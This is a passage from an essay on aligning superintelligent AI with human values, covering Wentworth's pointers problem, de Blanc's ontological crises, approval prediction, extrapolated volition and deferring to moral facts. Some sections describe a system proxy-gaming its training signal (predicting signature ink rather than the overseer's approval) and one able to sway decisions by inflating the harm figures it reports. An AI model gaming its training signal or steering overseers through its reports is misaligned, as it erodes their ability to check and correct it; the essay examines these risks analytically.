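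Conitzer finds none of these arrangements completely satisfactory. He concludes that many current approaches to alignment (making AI systems do what people want) would not be enough for a system as far above us as we are above ants. He allows that someone may think of an arrangement he has missed.

Conitzer also considers why people might reasonably work on those approaches anyway. AI may become cleverer than we are and still leave little that people can't understand with effort and help. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, and notes that after a century people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics, although bewilderment is weak evidence of a limit. Less alien systems could also pose other dangers. A system might merely outpace people at engineering, imitate them well without much understanding, or build a more powerful successor. It might also understand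 everything except what it is like to be human. People could also settle for one of the imperfect arrangements, as long as they acknowledged what they were giving up.

The overseer is in a better position than the analogy suggests. Ants can't ask for "whatever keeps the colony alive", just as a honeybee can't represent an economic crisis, but the overseer can ask for whatever lengthens lives in district 14 and can approve a treatment that nobody understands if it works in a trial. But the anteater farms also came from letting humans do whatever achieved a stated result, so she needs to be careful about which results she asks for.

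### Counting only familiar effects

The overseer could count only effects that she understands. She would defer to the system about facts, such as how long people with filters will live, and judge for herself how good or bad those facts are. Becoming trelline would count only if it led to something she already cared about. Her questions, such as whether people will live past seventy, would usually have definite answers. But a child who followed the same policy would conclude that plagiarism is harmless if nobody discovers it.

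The system might try to fill the gap by studying her choices. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx points out that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. The overseer has often chosen between saving money and saving lives, but she has never knowingly made a district trelline or prevented one from becoming trelline. Her past choices fit both with her not caring whether a district is trelline and with her being horrified by it.

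Even familiar values are hard for a system to identify. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world has a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world as highly as the others. When the pictures do show mass graves, he ranks the world low. The system might conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

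People care mostly about things whose existence they infer, such as other people's happiness or the guarded diamond shown in the video. The system has mistakenly assumed that they care about what they observe. Someone who pays to have her name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system wants it to be there, even if she would never find out that the engineers had left it off.

Wentworth adds that the things people care about belong to their own model of the world, which may be wrong. For example, a man might want his grandmother's ghost to really be happy, so believing that it is wouldn't be enough for him. There are no ghosts, so a system meant to help him will make bad predictions if it uses his model, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what he cares about. Asking him to rank the system's possible actions wouldn't avoid the problem, because the actions may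 not fit his model either, just as a medieval philosopher could hardly have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

Some concepts carry over between different models. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model would recognise trees as a pattern, because examining one tree tells you something about others. He doesn't have a general method for finding out which concepts carry over, or what they correspond to.

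### Moving a goal into a new model

An agent can face the same problem when it improves its own model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model contains. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. Its designers could have avoided this by giving it a goal about its sensor readings, which don't depend on the model. But de Blanc finds that unsatisfactory, because designers care about the room and the readings are only a proxy.

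In his small example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost cell. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc looks for a way of translating between the two models that lets each imitate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates its position into the other model, takes a step there and translates the result back, it should end up about where a step in its own model would have taken it. Both models should also predict the same observations. A computer search produced this translation:

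| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

To find the value of a new cell, the agent averages the values of the old cells it corresponds to, weighted by their probabilities. The old goal gave the last cell a value of 1 and the others 0, so the values of the five new cells are

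0, 0, 0, 0, 1

The agent should still stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

But suppose its goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells. The same translation would then give

0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0

Under the translated goal, the agent should now stand in the fourth cell. In the old corridor, the third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, so the original goal didn't need to distinguish between these descriptions. In the longer corridor, they fit different cells. The translation selects the cell one step from the right end because that makes the two models match better, but the original goal gave no reason to prefer it.

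De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The search also settled on different translations depending on where it started, and he reported the best of ten runs.

People have had to extend their own values in a similar way. Before hospitals had mechanical ventilators, a patient's heart and brain stopped at nearly the same time, so people rarely needed to ask which one mattered to being alive. Once a ventilator could keep the heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped, doctors and lawmakers had to decide, and more facts about hearts and brains would not have been enough to settle the question. The overseer could face a similar choice if the system found that "a long life" covered two things that had always occurred together until now. Even a question in familiar words could then have no definite answer until someone decided how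 the words should apply.

### What a person would accept

The overseer might try to avoid all this by telling the system to do whatever she would accept after careful thought. The system wouldn't have to translate "a long life" correctly, because her approval would settle each case. But it would still have to use its own model to interpret "she" and "accept".

Suppose developers train the system to predict whether the overseer will approve a plan, and check its predictions against her signature on a form. Her opinion, the movement of her pen and the ink on the paper go together throughout training. In the worst case, the system models everything as quantum fields and has no concept of a person. It could still get every answer right by predicting the ink. This would be harmless while she signed every form. But if the system later made 10,000 decisions a day without her, there would be no ink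 to predict. Its judgments about what she would accept would then depend on how it generalized from training, which never required it to distinguish her opinion from the ink.

An optimist could reply that the system only has to predict how she would answer questions such as "Would you count this as accepting the plan?", that it can do this without sharing her concepts, and that training gives it constant practice. Models often behave differently outside their training conditions, but general progress on that problem would help here too. The agency could also make sure somebody was always available to answer.

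These replies are persuasive for decisions the overseer could review. If she secretly checked 200 of the 10,000 decisions each day, she would probably notice if the system started doing something bizarre. But her checks would show only what she accepts with her current understanding. If the instruction refers to what she would accept once she understood "trelline", she can't supply any correct answers for the system to learn from.

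The quantum example is extreme, and there is good reason to expect a model trained on human writing to represent approval much as people do. But *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* points out that even a perfect model of human judgement would not solve the problem of the stolen diamond, which is that what looks good to people may not be good.

### Deferring to a wiser self

The overseer could instead ask what she would want if she understood the matter fully. This is the right question on the theory in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), which holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, explains that this means we would want to want it if we were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. He concludes that people may already have some values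 that they can't yet comprehend. So it might be bad by the overseer's own standards for district 14 to become trelline, even though the prospect doesn't bother her.

Indirect normativity applies this idea to AI. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying a system's values indirectly, for instance by referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. One version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* (2014). The system would try to do what we would have wished it to do if we had developed further under favourable conditions. This would let us outgrow the mistakes that a system following a fixed list of today's moral beliefs would preserve.

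The overseer would be deferring to an ideal version of herself and relying on the system to report what that person would want. This has a definite answer only if her possible ideal selves largely agree. Suppose the system could work out 1,000 ways she might come to understand "trelline", each with different teachers and experiences. If she ended up opposed to it in 970 of them, she could reasonably act on that. If she ended up opposed in 520 and delighted in 480, the system would have no single preference to report.

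Someone also has to decide which of these ways count as ideal. Patient explanation presumably does, and a drug that makes every new idea seem wonderful doesn't, but many cases are less clear. If the overseer decides, she may make a mistake she would have avoided with better understanding. If her ideal self decides, we first need to know which ways are ideal in order to identify that self.

Perfect acquaintance might also be impossible for anyone with a human brain. The ideal overseer would then differ from the real one as much as an ant that understood relativity would differ from an ordinary ant, and it isn't obvious why the real overseer should care what the ideal one wanted. Norlin (1995) reviews Connie Rosati's attack on theories that define a person's good by what her fully informed self would want for her. Rosati argues that what is good for someone has to connect with what she cares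 about. The overseer could preserve more of this connection by increasing her understanding in small steps, endorsing each one before she took it, but she might never get far enough to understand "trelline".

Suppose there is a determinate answer and the system knows it. In the lecture notes *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) asks whether people would welcome an oracle that told them what has value. If they only want the correct answer, the oracle saves them trouble. But perhaps the point of asking is to work through the thoughts and feelings oneself, in which case the oracle would be no more welcome than someone who names the killer when you are on the first page of a thriller. Svavarsdóttir suggests that supporters of theories like Lewis's should take this second view. An agency deciding about filters, however, would find the correct answer very useful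 even if nobody there had worked through anything. Someone deciding what to do with her own life has more reason to want to reach the answer herself.

Lewis also thought that nothing could be a value if we would not be disposed to value it even under ideal conditions. He challenged doubters to describe in detail a specific counterexample. Svavarsdóttir replies that theology can supply one. If she is right, people at least seem able to make sense of the idea that even their ideal selves could be wrong about what matters.

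### Deferring on value itself

The overseer could therefore ask the system whether it is bad for a district to be trelline, without mentioning herself in the question. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a proposal of this kind, called "moral rightness". Developers would give a system the goal of doing what is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to work out what that is.

Conitzer thinks that the safety of leaving such matters to a superintelligent system depends partly on moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. If realism is true, the system is more likely than we are to discover these facts. It might then be inclined to act on them, or need only a little prompting. If realism is false, there are no such facts to help correct errors in the system's training, and it will be harder to avoid results like the anteater farms.

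On this approach, the overseer defers to the moral facts as the system reports them. Her question probably has a determinate answer if moral realism is true. Otherwise, the answer depends on somebody's attitudes, and she has to decide whose attitudes count.

Even if realism is true, deferring could go badly. A system might know what is right and not do it, or it might do it at our expense. Conitzer asks whether we would accept letting humanity gradually go extinct and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard if that turned out to be the right thing to do.

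The overseer would also find moral reports harder to check than reports about deaths. She could see whether the system agreed with people about familiar cases, such as torture and broken promises, but a system that merely imitated people's moral opinions would pass that test. If it disagreed with nearly everyone, she would have to work out whether it had made a moral discovery or a mistake. She could do this if it gave arguments she could follow, but an argument that depended on what it is to be trelline would not help her.

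Conitzer suggests that aligning superintelligent AI may be a "philosophy-complete" problem, meaning doing it really well would require solving every other problem in philosophy. He adapts the term from "NP-complete" in computer science. Researchers who learn that a problem is NP-complete usually stop looking for a method that is always fast and exact, but they still find methods that work reasonably well in practice. Conitzer hopes people can do the same for alignment, perhaps with help from less advanced AI and a long period of reflection.

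The agency has to decide about filters before then. Suppose the filters would give people in district 14 a total of 2,000 extra years of life, and the system reports that becoming trelline would be as bad as losing 5,000. Let *p* be the probability that this report is right, and suppose that becoming trelline doesn't matter at all if it is wrong. The filters are worth fitting if

2,000 > 5,000 × *p*

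which is true if *p* is below 40%. The overseer doesn't need to know *p* exactly, only whether it is above or below this limit.

But the figure of 5,000 also came from the system. If it had reported five million, the limit would have been 0.04%, and she could hardly be that sure the report was wrong. A system that can choose the number can therefore decide almost any question for her. She could prevent this by setting a maximum in advance, such as 1,000 years of life for any harm that nobody at the agency understands. She would then fit the filters whatever the system reported about trelline districts, which would be a terrible mistake if the harm really was five million lost years.
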